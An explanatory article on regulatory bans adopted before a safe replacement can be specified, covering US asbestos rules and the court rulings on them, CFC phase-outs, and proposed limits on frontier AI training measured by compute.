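# Banning a technology before a safe alternative can be specified

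## What a ban without a named replacement is

A ban without a named replacement is a rule that forbids a dangerous practice before anyone can specify a safe way to do the same job. Governments, and in one case the scientists involved, have adopted such rules for building materials, refrigerants, laboratory experiments, power plants and aircraft. Since about 2023, researchers and some legislators have proposed a similar ban on training the most capable AI models.

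Asbestos is a clear example. In July 1989 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned almost all products containing asbestos, a mineral fibre that causes lung cancer and other fatal diseases, in three stages running to 1997. The agency assigned each product to the stage by which it expected a replacement to be on the market. EPA's *Asbestos* (1989), the published rule, gives the agency's view that replacements "already exist or will soon exist" for every product on the list. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set most of the rule aside, finding that some of the banned products had no replacement and that the agency was counting on the ban itself to bring one about.

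### Kinds of rule

A ban, or prohibition, forbids a practice and sets no conditions under which it could continue. For example, a law might forbid the sale of petrol cars. If the legislature intends the ban to be temporary, it is a moratorium, or halt, whether or not the law specifies when it ends.

A design standard for cars would require every maker to fit a particular kind of catalytic converter. A performance standard would limit the grams of carbon monoxide a car may emit per mile and let the maker choose how to meet the limit. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002), a report on a Harvard workshop of regulators and scholars, treats the two as ends of a spectrum, since most real rules fall somewhere between. It also notes that performance standards can be loose or tight. A railway regulator can require that trackside vegetation not become a fire hazard, which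 leaves much to judgment, or that it stay at least three feet from the track, which anyone can measure.

A technology-forcing rule requires industry to do something by a set date that no one can yet do, so that industry must invent a way. Equitable Growth (2016), a Washington research centre, calls the Clean Air Act of 1970 probably the most famous American example. Congress wanted new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides by 1975. According to the National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006), it was not clear in 1970 how makers would do this, and the act allowed any technology. In 1973, TIME reported, the head of the EPA gave the industry an extra year to meet the full limits and set interim ones. Makers introduced a catalyst for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide in 1975, and one that also dealt with nitrogen oxides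 in 1981. Such a rule would have worked as a ban for any maker who had nothing to fit when the limits came into force.

### Lacking a design and lacking a test

Congress had no design for a clean car in 1970, but it had a way to recognise one. A technician could run a car through a fixed driving cycle, collect the exhaust and measure the pollutants, whatever device the maker had installed. This is an acceptance test, a measurement or procedure by which a regulator can recognise a safe design without having named it beforehand. Such a test needs a pass mark as well as a way to measure. Engineers could measure the loudness of a sonic boom long before anyone agreed how loud a boom people on the ground should have to accept, and until then the measurement could not settle whether a given aircraft should fly.

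What a ban can do depends heavily on whether the regulator lacks a design, a test or both.

For car exhaust, there was a test but no design that could pass it. A regulator in that position can set a deadline and wait. The risks are mostly cost and timing, because industry may have nothing that passes by the deadline, but there will be little doubt about whether a design passes.

Sometimes replacements exist but their risks are unmeasured, as with asbestos brake linings. Several EPA witnesses conceded under cross-examination that the substitute fibres also posed a cancer risk, and an engineering study the agency had commissioned did not settle whether the substitutes would be safe. The agency argued that a product known to kill should not stay on the market until someone had fully quantified the risk of everything that might replace it. The Fifth Circuit answered that "a death is a death",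 whichever product causes it, and that the agency had to weigh credible evidence that the substitutes were dangerous. Both positions have force. If the EPA's view prevails and the replacement later proves harmful, specialists call the result a regrettable substitution.

The hardest case has neither a safe design nor an agreed test. Even if an inventor submitted a perfectly safe design, the regulator would have no accepted way to tell it from a dangerous one. A deadline does little here, since nobody can say what would meet it. Part of the reason, according to Coglianese and colleagues, is that an inspector can monitor a smokestack continuously, but no one can directly measure performance on rare catastrophes such as a reactor meltdown, so the regulator has to rely on predictions. Their workshop discussed prescribing a design known to work well as a fallback for high-risk fields, but a regulator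 can't do that when no such design is known.

The table places the main historical cases by how things stood when each ban or halt began.

| Case | Safe design at the start | Acceptance test at the start | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos products, US, 1989 | Replacements for many products, none for some | Little evidence on the replacements' own risks | Mostly replacements of unmeasured risk |
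| CFCs (refrigerants and propellants), 1987 | None for many uses | Estimates of ozone damage, toxicity tests | A test but no design |
| Recombinant DNA (joining genes from different organisms), 1974 | None agreed | None; scientists wrote containment rules during the halt | Neither |
| Gain-of-function research (here, making pathogens more dangerous), US funding pause, 2014 | None agreed | Expert judgment, no agreed level of acceptable risk | Neither |
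| New nuclear plants, California, 1976 | No permanent disposal for spent fuel | An official finding that a disposal technology exists | A test, of a kind, but no design |
| Civil supersonic flight over US land, 1973 | No quiet supersonic airliner | Instruments, but no agreed limit on the boom | Neither |
| Heritable genome editing (changes that descendants inherit), from 2015 | No method known to avoid unintended changes | Laboratory checks, but none for effects on later generations | Neither |
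| Frontier AI training, proposed | None | None agreed | Neither |

Some of these classifications are debatable, and cases can change category. CFCs started with a test for a replacement but no design for one, and within a few years they also raised the problem of unmeasured replacements. In *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993), EPA proposed to evaluate the substitutes then coming into use and restrict those for which a less harmful alternative existed. Recombinant DNA left the bottom category fairly quickly, once experiments could be checked against containment rules.

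### Training a frontier model, and why limits refer to compute

The AI models at issue are very long lists of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training is the process of finding those numbers. In pre-training, the model predicts the next word or word-fragment (a token) in a text, and software compares the prediction with the real token and adjusts every parameter slightly to make the real token more likely. This process covers trillions of tokens and runs on many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Frontier training is training at or beyond the most capable level yet reached.

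No engineer writes down the behaviour that training produces, and researchers cannot yet read it reliably from the model's parameters. Developers learn what a model can do largely by trying it out. So a regulator who wants a design to approve can examine only a training recipe, which does not determine how the model will behave.

What a regulator can count is arithmetic. Training compute is the number of operations that go into a model, in units of FLOP. (FLOPS, with a capital S, is a speed, the number of operations a machine performs each second.) A common rule of thumb puts pre-training at six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 400 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens of text needs

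6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model above that level poses systemic risk, and imposes extra duties. As of July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these figures, was Grok 4's, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about fifty times that level. The group estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

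The AI Act's threshold triggers obligations but doesn't ban anything, whereas some draft international agreements set ceilings. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares four of these agreements, whose limits on total training compute range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The lowest limit would have prohibited Grok 4, which used 500 times that much compute. The highest is twice Grok 4's total, and training compute would double in about five months at the growth rate Epoch AI reports.

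Compute became the usual yardstick for practical reasons. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists three: there are fairly authoritative methods for measuring it, a developer can estimate it before building the model, and the data centre's operator may be able to verify it. Most measures of danger have none of these properties, and an estimate made in advance matters a great deal to anyone who wants to stop a training run before it starts. The report also describes weaknesses. Better algorithms get more capability from the same compute, so any fixed threshold becomes outdated, and compute predicts risk poorly because it leaves out how people distribute and use the model. The report concludes that compute thresholds may work best as a low-effort first filter.

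Training compute has also become a weaker measure of a model's capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning and inference compute, the compute a model uses while answering, have both become more important relative to pre-training. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold regimes and finds that none attaches any duty to inference. A developer could therefore stay under a training limit and still get better results by letting the model work longer on each problem.

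A compute limit is not an acceptance test, because it selects training runs by size, and a large run may be harmless while a smaller one is not. The American rule on supersonic flight similarly limits the speed of the aircraft rather than the noise on the ground. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper in favour of a mechanism for pausing AI development, calls compute an indirect proxy. It still favours compute over evaluations (tests of what a finished model can do) as the main trigger for a pause, arguing that evaluations may miss unforeseen risks.

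### Why frontier training usually counts as lacking both

A good evaluation can show that a model is plainly too weak to help anyone build a weapon, and such a model is safe in that respect however it tends to behave. But this test can't show that a model with the dangerous ability is safe. Frontier training aims at more capable models, so the test stops working at roughly the level of capability where a ban would apply.

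For a model that could do serious harm, the obvious candidate for a test is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Developers already publish similar arguments, but there is no agreement on when one succeeds. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models' automating research and development was very low. METR, an outside evaluator that had also seen non-public material, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's report did not adequately support this claim. The claim could still be true, and a better argument for it might be possible. But a regulator who had to decide on that evidence would have faced a disagreement between the developer and the reviewer, with no agreed standard for settling it.

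Some people expect this to last. Irving (2026), a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, argues in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* that the most basic disputes about AI safety will stay open until it is too late to change course. He concludes that development should pause now. His piece is an opinion essay, and someone who shares his view of the uncertainty could still reject a pause, not least because waiting for those disputes to end might take a very long time. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, makes a narrower point about treaty design, which is that how to determine when safety research and society's defences have advanced enough to resume development "is an open problem".

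### The working parts of a ban, and two ways of getting the end wrong

Any ban of this kind has to settle who must prove whether a replacement exists. The regulator may have to show that there is one, or at least weigh its absence, before banning anything, or the maker may have to show that there is none in order to continue. The ban also needs a deadline, which can be immediate or far enough off for industry to invent a replacement. Exemptions cover uses that people cannot give up in the meantime, such as asbestos in rocket engines, which the EPA left out of its ban. Someone must also approve replacements as they appear, or the ban may replace one harm with another.

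How a ban affects research depends on the technology. Bans on asbestos brakes were not meant to stop engineers from testing new linings. With dangerous pathogens and frontier models, the experiment may itself be the hazard, so a halt can also stop some of the work that would show how to proceed safely. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, says the world does not yet have the technical and governance tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately, and asks the US government to back an international effort to develop them.

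Drafters tend to neglect the remaining part, the ending. Finke looked at arms-control and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found none with specific criteria for ending the treaty as a whole. The treaties deal mainly with states that want to leave early.

A ban can end before anyone has dealt with the hazard, either because a date passes or because interested parties could satisfy the lifting condition on paper. It can also outlast its reason, so that people go without benefits they could safely have had. Finke expects pressure in both directions. Companies with money at stake would work to meet the letter of a lifting condition whatever its purpose, while other actors might spend resources to keep the limits in place after safe development had become possible. Drafters cannot easily guard against both. A calendar date is easy to verify but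 carries almost no information about risk, while a condition that tracks the risk closely is hard to verify, and the parties will argue over whether it has been met. An acceptance test eases this conflict because it tracks the hazard and can be checked. Without one, a government may be making a mistake whether it keeps its ban or lifts it, and it has no agreed way to find out.

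## Asbestos and the burden of proving that a replacement exists

When nobody knows whether a safe replacement exists, the law still has to decide which side loses. American regulators, judges and legislators have argued over how to do this for asbestos since 1979. The latest court decision, in November 2026, left an asbestos ban in force without settling the argument.

### The 1989 rule

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 allowed the EPA to restrict any chemical that presented an "unreasonable risk" to health or the environment. *Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild, 2023), a legal history that draws on the agency's archives, describes asbestos as the test case for this power. The EPA announced in 1979 that it was considering a rule, and a panel it appointed reviewed more than a hundred studies. The agency concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. It issued the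 final rule ten years after the announcement.

The first stage took effect in August 1990 and covered floor materials, clothing, roofing felt, pipeline wrap and any new use of asbestos. The second stage, due in August 1993, was to cover most brakes and other friction products. The last, due in August 1996, was to cover cement pipe, shingles and replacement brake linings for vehicles already on the road. Neither later stage took effect, because the Fifth Circuit set the rule aside in 1991. The EPA had put the replacement linings last because it is harder to develop an asbestos-free lining for a brake designed around asbestos. At each stage, the rule gave companies an extra year or more to sell remaining stock.

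The agency dealt with missing replacements in two ways. It left a few uses out of the ban, including rocket engines and battery separators, reasoning that a ban is very costly when there is no sign of an affordable replacement. For the uses it did ban, companies could apply for a waiver that temporarily extended the deadline if no adequate replacement had appeared by then.

The EPA estimated that the rule would save 202 lives by the year 2000, or 148 if it discounted future lives the way economists discount future money. The rule would cost about $450–800 million, depending on the price of the substitutes. That averages between $2.2 million and $5.4 million per life saved, but the cost per life varied greatly between products.

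### Why a ban needed more evidence than a warning label

Manufacturers and others challenged the rule in the Fifth Circuit, which decided the case in October 1991. Courts usually uphold an agency's rule unless it is arbitrary or capricious, but Congress had set a stricter standard for rules under this Act. They had to be supported by "substantial evidence", meaning evidence in the record that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate. The challengers still had to show that the rule was invalid, but the EPA had to justify its conclusion that each product posed an unreasonable risk no matter how it was regulated.

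The Act also required the EPA to protect people "using the least burdensome requirements". It listed seven kinds of measure, starting with a complete ban and including limits on particular uses, warning labels, record-keeping, and rules for commercial use and disposal. The court read the list as running from most to least burdensome. Under that reading, the EPA had to start with the least burdensome measure, work out the costs and benefits of each, and explain why nothing short of a ban would reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

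The agency hadn't done this. It had compared no further regulation with an end to asbestos manufacture, and the five versions of the ban it considered differed only in their dates. It left out lesser measures because it reasoned that no exposure is free of risk, so any of them would still allow some deaths. The court replied that Congress had not asked for zero risk. Few products would escape a ban if an agency only had to show that the world would be safer without them.

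The court also objected that the EPA had rejected the lesser measures partly because it assumed the government would enforce workplace limits badly. The judges held that poor enforcement is a reason for better enforcement. This is a fair legal point, but a regulator predicting deaths has to consider what employers actually do. The same disagreement arose again in 2026.

### Products with nothing to replace them

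The court found the ban on products for which no replacement yet existed "most problematical." The Act required the EPA to consider the availability of substitutes for each use. The EPA replied that the ban itself would bring about replacements, and the judges accepted part of this argument. They agreed that a ban can lead to great innovation, and that an agency may issue standards that no existing technology can meet, as regulators do with technology-forcing deadlines. But they held that the EPA needed a stronger case to ban a product with no replacement than to ban one that people could easily do without. The economics support them, because users with no replacement lose the whole benefit of the product for a period no one can state in advance, while users with a replacement lose only the difference in price and performance.

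The EPA then argued that it should not have to meet a heavier burden at the start, because if inventors failed, companies could use the waiver to get an extension and carry on as though there had been no ban. The court disagreed. A company had to convince the EPA that it deserved a waiver, and the agency had said it might grant them only "in very limited circumstances". A company that could not persuade the agency would have to obey the ban even if no replacement existed.

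An automatic waiver would have met this objection, but it would also have removed most of the pressure on manufacturers to develop replacements before the deadline, since a manufacturer without one could have kept its market. The EPA wanted discretion over waivers to maintain that pressure, but the court would not let it rely on a discretionary waiver in place of evidence.

### Brakes and pipes

Friction products accounted for more than 102 of the 148 lives, after discounting, that the EPA estimated its rule would save. The court called the agency's work on these products the most impressive part of the rule. The judges wrote that they would have been tempted to uphold the ban if the challengers had disputed only the estimates of asbestos deaths.

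The court thought a ban on asbestos brakes appeared reasonable for new vehicles, nearly all of which already came with asbestos-free disc brakes. Older vehicles were more difficult because their brakes relied on asbestos for insulation, and linings of another material might stop them less well. A witness who had helped write the engineering study commissioned by the EPA testified that deaths from extra skidding accidents would outweigh any health benefit from changing the fibres, though the study itself did not conclude this.

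The EPA had no acceptance test for asbestos-free brake linings. It responded to the safety concern by saying that no federal regulations covered these linings, and that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the road safety regulator, would soon issue some. The court found that a future standard could not support a present ban, and added that the problem with the linings might be technical, in which case regulation would not make them work. A federal braking standard for replacement linings would have helped whether or not the problem was technical, because manufacturers could have tested their products against it and the EPA could have set its deadline according to how many passed.

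The ban on asbestos-cement water and sewage pipe would save about three lives in thirteen years. The likely replacements were PVC and ductile iron. The EPA conceded that the cancer risk to an individual from producing PVC might equal the risk from producing asbestos-cement pipe, and that the risk from iron pipe could be comparable for the population as a whole. It thought the iron figure was probably too high but offered little support. In a separate proceeding, it had estimated that PVC plants might cause as many as 20 cancer deaths a year, which strict controls might cut to one.

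This contrast, which the court emphasized, isn't quite the right one. The 20 deaths came from PVC plants in general, and many of those plants would presumably have kept running with or without the ban on asbestos pipe. The relevant figure was the number of deaths from the additional PVC made because of the ban, and neither the agency nor the court had it.

The court required the EPA to compare risks only once an interested party produced credible evidence that a likely replacement was dangerous. The agency did not have to find and test every possible replacement, and it could disregard evidence put forward merely to cause delay. This gives the makers of the old product a strong reason to fund research into the dangers of the new one. The makers of the new product have the opposite incentive, but if no replacement exists yet, there may be nobody on that side of the argument.

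### The price of a life saved

The EPA put the cost of banning asbestos pipe at $128–227 million, for about three lives:

$128 million ÷ 3 ≈ $43 million per life

$227 million ÷ 3 ≈ $76 million per life

Asbestos pipe accounted for roughly 28% of the rule's cost and 2% of the lives it was expected to save. The agency's figures for the other products, as the court reported them, vary widely.

| Product | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost of the ban ($ million) | Cost per life ($ million) |
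|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes and other friction products | More than 102 | Low; the court gave no figure | – |
| Gaskets | 32 | 207–263 | 6–8 |
| Coatings | 3.33 | 46–181 | 14–54 |
| Pipe | About 3 | 128–227 | 43–76 |
| Paper products | 0.60 | 4–5 | 7–8 |
| Shingles | 0.32 | 23–34 | 72–106 |

If the ranges can simply be added, the five products with a stated cost account for about $410–710 million of the total. That leaves perhaps $40–90 million for everything else, including the brakes, so the brake ban would cost well under $1 million per life saved. The EPA had combined one very cost-effective ban with several that were poor value. The court noted in a footnote that swallowed toothpicks would kill more than twice as many Americans over the period as the bans on pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save.

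Some of these numbers were weak. Most of the estimated benefit of banning asbestos gaskets depended on exposures that the EPA had extrapolated from similar work, for example by using exposure during installation to estimate exposure during repair. The EPA adopted this method only after the public hearings had closed, so nobody could cross-examine its experts about it. Without the extrapolation, the estimated number of lives saved by the gasket ban fell from 32 to 6.68, at a cost of about $31–39 million per life.

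The largest problem was that the EPA counted lives saved only up to 2000 and described any later ones as "unquantified benefits". A worker aged twenty when the rule came out would still have been at risk more than thirty years after the count stopped. The court held that unquantified benefits may tip a close case but are not a "trump card" that justifies any cost, particularly when the agency has left them unquantified by choosing a short period. A longer period would have raised the estimates of both lives saved and costs.

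Another of the court's corrections weakened the case for the ban. The EPA had discounted each life at 3% a year from the date of exposure, and the court said it should have used the date of injury. Asbestos diseases take decades to appear. With a thirty-year delay, each life counts as 1 ÷ 1.03³⁰, or about 0.41, and the cost of the pipe ban rises to roughly $100–180 million per life. People disagree about whether lives should be discounted at all, but the court did it for consistency because the agency was discounting the costs.

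### Did cost-benefit analysis sink the ban?

The EPA never reissued the rule, and according to Rothschild it did not try to ban another existing chemical under the same section in the decades before Congress amended the Act. Many officials, environmental groups and politicians concluded that the law was hopeless, because the agency had spent ten years assembling a 45,000-page record on one of the best-known carcinogens and still lost. They put much of the blame on the requirement to weigh costs against benefits.

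Rothschild argues that the archives contradict this account. She attributes the failure largely to the EPA's dispute with the White House's Office of Management and Budget over whether the EPA or the workplace safety agency should deal with asbestos, and to the EPA's refusal to fully quantify the harms or put a money value on the benefits. She argues that the EPA could have justified the ban on cost-benefit grounds with information it already had.

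The court's opinion gives her considerable support. The judges criticised the thirteen-year period at length, and they were clearly willing to accept a ban whose benefits looked large relative to its costs. But her explanation works less well for brakes, which accounted for most of the lives the ban was expected to save. The court did not seriously object to the cost per life saved there. It rejected the brake ban because the EPA had studied neither less restrictive measures nor the dangers of the replacements, and a fuller count of asbestos deaths would not have supplied that evidence. A proper cost-benefit analysis would also count deaths caused by replacements, but to do that the agency needed to know more about brake linings, as well as to value lives differently.

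Part of the 1989 rule survived. The court allowed the EPA to ban products that were already out of production when the agency issued the rule, as well as future uses that no one had yet invented. No existing business depended on these products or uses, so the lack of a replacement harmed no one at the time.

### What Congress changed in 2016

By the 2010s, American states had more than 1,100 laws on harmful chemicals, and the chemical industry wanted uniform federal rules. This gave Democrats in Congress something to trade. Rothschild writes that they accepted broader federal power to override state controls, and that their first priority was to remove costs from the decision on whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk. She thinks this was the wrong bargain, because any other way of deciding would need much the same information and judgment.

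The amended Act separates two questions that the old one combined. The EPA first decides whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk, and it may not consider "costs or other nonrisk factors" when it decides. If the chemical does present such a risk, the EPA must write a rule. Arnold & Porter's *the chemical compound* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, describes a typical case from May 2026, in which the agency found, without considering cost, that the solvent 1,2-dichloroethane posed an unreasonable risk to workers in 15 uses. The next step was to write the rule.

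At that second step, the EPA does have to consider the likely economic consequences of its rule, and the costs and benefits of at least one alternative. But Congress deleted the words "least burdensome", so the EPA no longer has to start with the mildest option and rule out each one before moving to a stricter one.

Congress also rewrote the rules on replacements. When the EPA decides whether to ban a use, and how long to allow for the change, it must consider as far as practicable whether feasible alternatives that are better for health or the environment will be reasonably available when the ban takes effect. In 1991, the Fifth Circuit had objected to the EPA's reliance on replacements that did not exist yet, but the amended Act requires the EPA to forecast whether they will be available. If the EPA cannot foresee a suitable alternative, the Act treats that mainly as a reason to allow more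 time or a time-limited exemption for critical uses. The EPA cannot consider it when deciding whether the chemical is dangerous.

The EPA may restrict a chemical only "to the extent necessary" to remove the unreasonable risk, and courts still require substantial evidence.

### The 2024 rule and its chlorine deadlines

In March 2024, the EPA used the amended Act to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the type of asbestos that American industry still imported. Gelman (2026), a workers' compensation lawyer, lists these uses in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* as diaphragms for making chlorine, sheet gaskets, oilfield brake blocks, replacement vehicle brakes and some other gaskets. The 1989 ban had failed over replacement brakes.

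Chlorine production was the largest difficulty. Manufacturers make chlorine by passing an electric current through salt water, and in some plants an asbestos diaphragm keeps the products apart. Other plants already used a replacement, synthetic membranes, but converting a plant is a major construction project. The rule gave chlorine makers five years, until 2029, to stop using asbestos. A company converting several plants to membranes could keep using asbestos at a second plant until 2032 and at a third until 2036. From November 2024, plants also had to keep workers' exposure below an interim limit, as the American Chemistry Council (2026), a trade association, noted in a court filing.

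The EPA based its 1989 dates on predictions of when someone would invent an adequate product, whereas it based these 2024 dates on estimates of how long it takes to rebuild a factory around a process that engineers already understood, which is much easier to get right.

The EPA began to reconsider the ban in 2025, after a change of administration, but dropped the effort that July. By June 2026, as E&E News' *EPA defends Biden-era asbestos ban in court* reported, the agency was defending the rule before the Fifth Circuit. Industry groups argued that the rule went too far, while unions and public health groups argued that it did not go far enough.

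### Two rulings in the autumn of 2026

The judges wanted to know whether any party had standing, and had little interest in either argument. Standing requires a concrete injury that the rule caused and a court could remedy. "We need some standing," Judge Edith Brown Clement told the lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Seeks Standing Evidence in EPA’s Asbestos Case* (2026).

On 19 November 2026, the court dismissed every challenge. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, Judge Engelhardt (2026) wrote that the petitioners had to support their standing with specific facts, and that the industry associations had said almost nothing about it in their opening brief. They had not identified their members or explained how the rule injured them. Olin, a chlorine maker that the rule regulated directly, had withdrawn from the case in May.

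According to Gelman, the other challengers failed for different reasons. The United Steelworkers described thousands of workers who handle asbestos gaskets but did not name one. A firefighters' union cited data showing that firefighters develop mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, at twice the rate of the general population, but the court considered the union's claim of increased risk too conjectural. The law required the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization to have members, and it had only supporters.

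So the ban stands, and no court has decided whether the EPA had enough evidence for it. According to the American Chemistry Council, the industry argued in its opening brief that the rule went beyond "the extent necessary" and that the agency had considered no real alternative to a ban. This is close to the argument that succeeded in 1991, but it uses the wording of the new Act.

The same court had accepted a similar argument two months earlier. On 15 September 2026, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, it vacated the EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers, and the finding of risk behind the rule. The rule had prohibited 40 of the solvent's 53 uses and put strict controls on the other 13. The case was the first challenge to the new type of rule that the 2016 amendments require, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Mull Impact of EPA’s Worker Safety Issue in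 Solvent Rule* (2025). Bergeson (2026), in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*, quotes the court's conclusion that there were errors of law and that "substantial evidence did not support EPA's decision".

The EPA had made a single finding of unreasonable risk for the chemical as a whole, but the court held that the Act requires one for each use (summarized in Jones, 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). The difference affected relatively few uses. Bergeson notes that in 2020 the agency had assessed the 53 uses individually and found an unreasonable risk in 47.

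The court also rejected the EPA's assumption that workers do not wear protective equipment, which it found unsupported and inconsistent with existing workplace standards. As in the 1991 ruling on poor enforcement, the agency expected protective measures to fail in practice, and the court would not let it base a ban on that expectation without evidence. The assumption matters because a solvent that is dangerous to an unprotected worker may be tolerable to one with a good respirator, in which case a rule requiring respirators would be enough. Bergeson (2026), in *The East Fork Decision*, concludes more broadly that the EPA cannot dismiss information in its own record without a robust justification.

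Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025) reported that the EPA told the court in May 2025 that it would no longer defend two of its positions. The ruling therefore does not show how the rule would have fared if the agency had fully defended it.

Companies that used or sold the solvent challenged the solvent rule, while the challengers to the asbestos rule were associations that had not documented their members' injuries. The different outcomes therefore do not show that the EPA had better evidence against asbestos. If Olin had stayed in the asbestos case, the court might well have reached the merits. Engelhardt expressly declined to discuss what the solvent decision means for later challenges.

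### Who pays while nobody knows

After 1991, companies could keep making most asbestos products because the EPA lacked evidence about lesser measures and replacements, and the people who worked with those products bore the risk. It is hard to say how many died as a result. Rothschild cites an estimate of more than 40,000 asbestos deaths a year in the United States, but the diseases take decades to develop, so many of those people will have breathed the fibres long before the court ruled. The EPA estimated that the 1989 ban would save 202 lives over thirteen years, a far smaller figure that covers too short a period.

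The 1989 rule would have moved the risk to drivers of older cars and anyone in front of them, who would have been harmed if the replacement brake linings had performed badly. The 2024 rule divides the burden between chlorine workers, who accept some further years of limited asbestos exposure, and their employers, who pay for new plants.

The law has also tended to favour chemicals already on the market. The 1976 Act required a new chemical to pass through EPA review before anyone could sell it, but allowed tens of thousands of existing ones, including asbestos, to stay on sale without safety testing. A company that invented a new substance to replace asbestos could therefore face a review that asbestos had never passed. If the EPA then tried to ban asbestos, evidence against the new substance would count against the ban.

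The requirement of standing has a similar effect. A company can point to the cost of complying with a rule, and the chemistry associations could probably have fixed their standing problem by naming a few members and filing affidavits on time. The firefighters' problem was harder to fix because their evidence showed a higher rate of disease across a whole occupation but could not show which of them the gaps in the rule would harm.

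Much of the evidence that the EPA lacked in 1991 was obtainable. Engineers can measure an old car's stopping distance with a new brake lining, and toxicologists can study a substitute fibre. When such tests are available, the burden of proof determines who pays for them and who waits for the results. But the side with the burden of proof can't meet it at any expense if there is no agreed test, so it loses regardless of how safe or dangerous the product is.

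## CFCs and deadlines set before replacements existed

Regulators had an advantage with CFCs that the EPA lacked with brake linings. Chemists could estimate how much ozone a kilogram of a compound would destroy, even before anyone sold it. Governments relied on such estimates to set deadlines for refrigerators, foams and electronics before any factory made the replacements that many users would need.

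Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Chemists working for General Motors developed them as refrigerants around 1930, when most refrigerators used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride and a leak could poison the household. CFCs do not burn, are not very toxic and barely react with anything. Manufacturers later used them to propel sprays, blow foam and clean circuit boards.

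CFCs are stable enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, and a further reaction frees the chlorine to repeat the process thousands of times. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, causing more skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published this hypothesis in 1974.

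### Spray cans

In March 1978, three American agencies banned CFC propellants in nearly all sprays, exempting a few uses such as asthma inhalers. The EPA acted under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the law under which it later lost its asbestos rule. According to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978), manufacturers had to stop making CFCs for sprays in October 1978, stop filling cans with them in December, and stop shipping the cans between states the following April.

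The timetable could be this short because replacements were already on sale. When the agencies proposed the ban in 1977, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) noted that most other aerosols used different propellants, and that products without CFCs typically cost 8 to 19 cents less. According to SC Johnson's own account, *CFCs out of aerosol*, the company removed CFCs from its production lines in June 1975, though it left the aerosol business in several countries where it had no alternative. CFC releases from American aerosols fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, a drop of 41% before the ban began.

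The EPA expected the aerosol industry to lose $169–267 million a year for four years, and consumers to save $58–240 million a year. At the favourable ends of those ranges, consumers would have saved more than the industry lost, even without counting the benefit to the ozone layer. The main drawback of the replacements was that propane and butane are extremely flammable. POGO's *Aerosols Give Big Business and Public Big Boom* (1994), a watchdog group's report, complained that the public had not had enough warning.

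According to the EPA, the ban cut CFC use in American aerosols by about 95% and total American consumption by nearly half. But refrigeration, foam and solvent uses kept growing, and by 1985 the country was using more CFCs than before 1974. CFCs from these uses also damaged the ozone layer, but the ban covered only aerosols. The EPA had expected to decide in 1979 whether to control coolants and other uses, but it never got past a preliminary notice.

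### Refrigerators, foams and circuit boards

A refrigerator evaporates a fluid inside the cabinet to absorb heat, then compresses the vapour so that it condenses and releases the heat outside. Engineers choose the compressor, seals and oil to suit a particular fluid. In household refrigerators and car air conditioners, that fluid was usually CFC-12, which boils at about −30 °C.

The closest candidate without chlorine was HFC-134a, which boils at about −26 °C. It did not mix with the mineral oil in existing compressors, so oil would have collected in the cold part of the circuit and left the compressor short of lubrication. No company made it in commercial quantities, and nobody had exposed animals to it for long enough to check for cancer. HCFC-22, already common in home air conditioners, worked at a much higher pressure and needed different equipment.

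Foam makers used CFC-11, which boils at about 24 °C. The heat of the reaction that forms polyurethane turns it into gas, which stays in the foam's bubbles and conducts heat poorly. A refrigerator maker who changed the gas might have needed thicker walls or a more powerful compressor to keep food as cold. In electronics, CFC-113 dissolved the residue left by soldering without attacking plastic parts. US military specifications called for CFC-113 on many circuit boards, so a supplier could not simply switch to another cleaner, even after finding one that worked.

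### A limit on the weighted total

In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica disappeared each spring. CFC emissions from every country mix in the atmosphere, so the EPA concluded that growth elsewhere could easily offset cuts by a few countries. Twenty-three governments, including that of the United States, signed the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* in September 1987.

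The treaty's first step, set out in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2A*, was to cap each country's consumption of the main CFCs at its 1986 level from July 1989. Producers could exceed their 1986 output by up to 10%, but only for limited purposes, mainly to supply developing countries. The limit on consumption fell to 80% of the 1986 level in July 1993 and to 50% in July 1998. Developing countries with low CFC consumption could delay each step by ten years.

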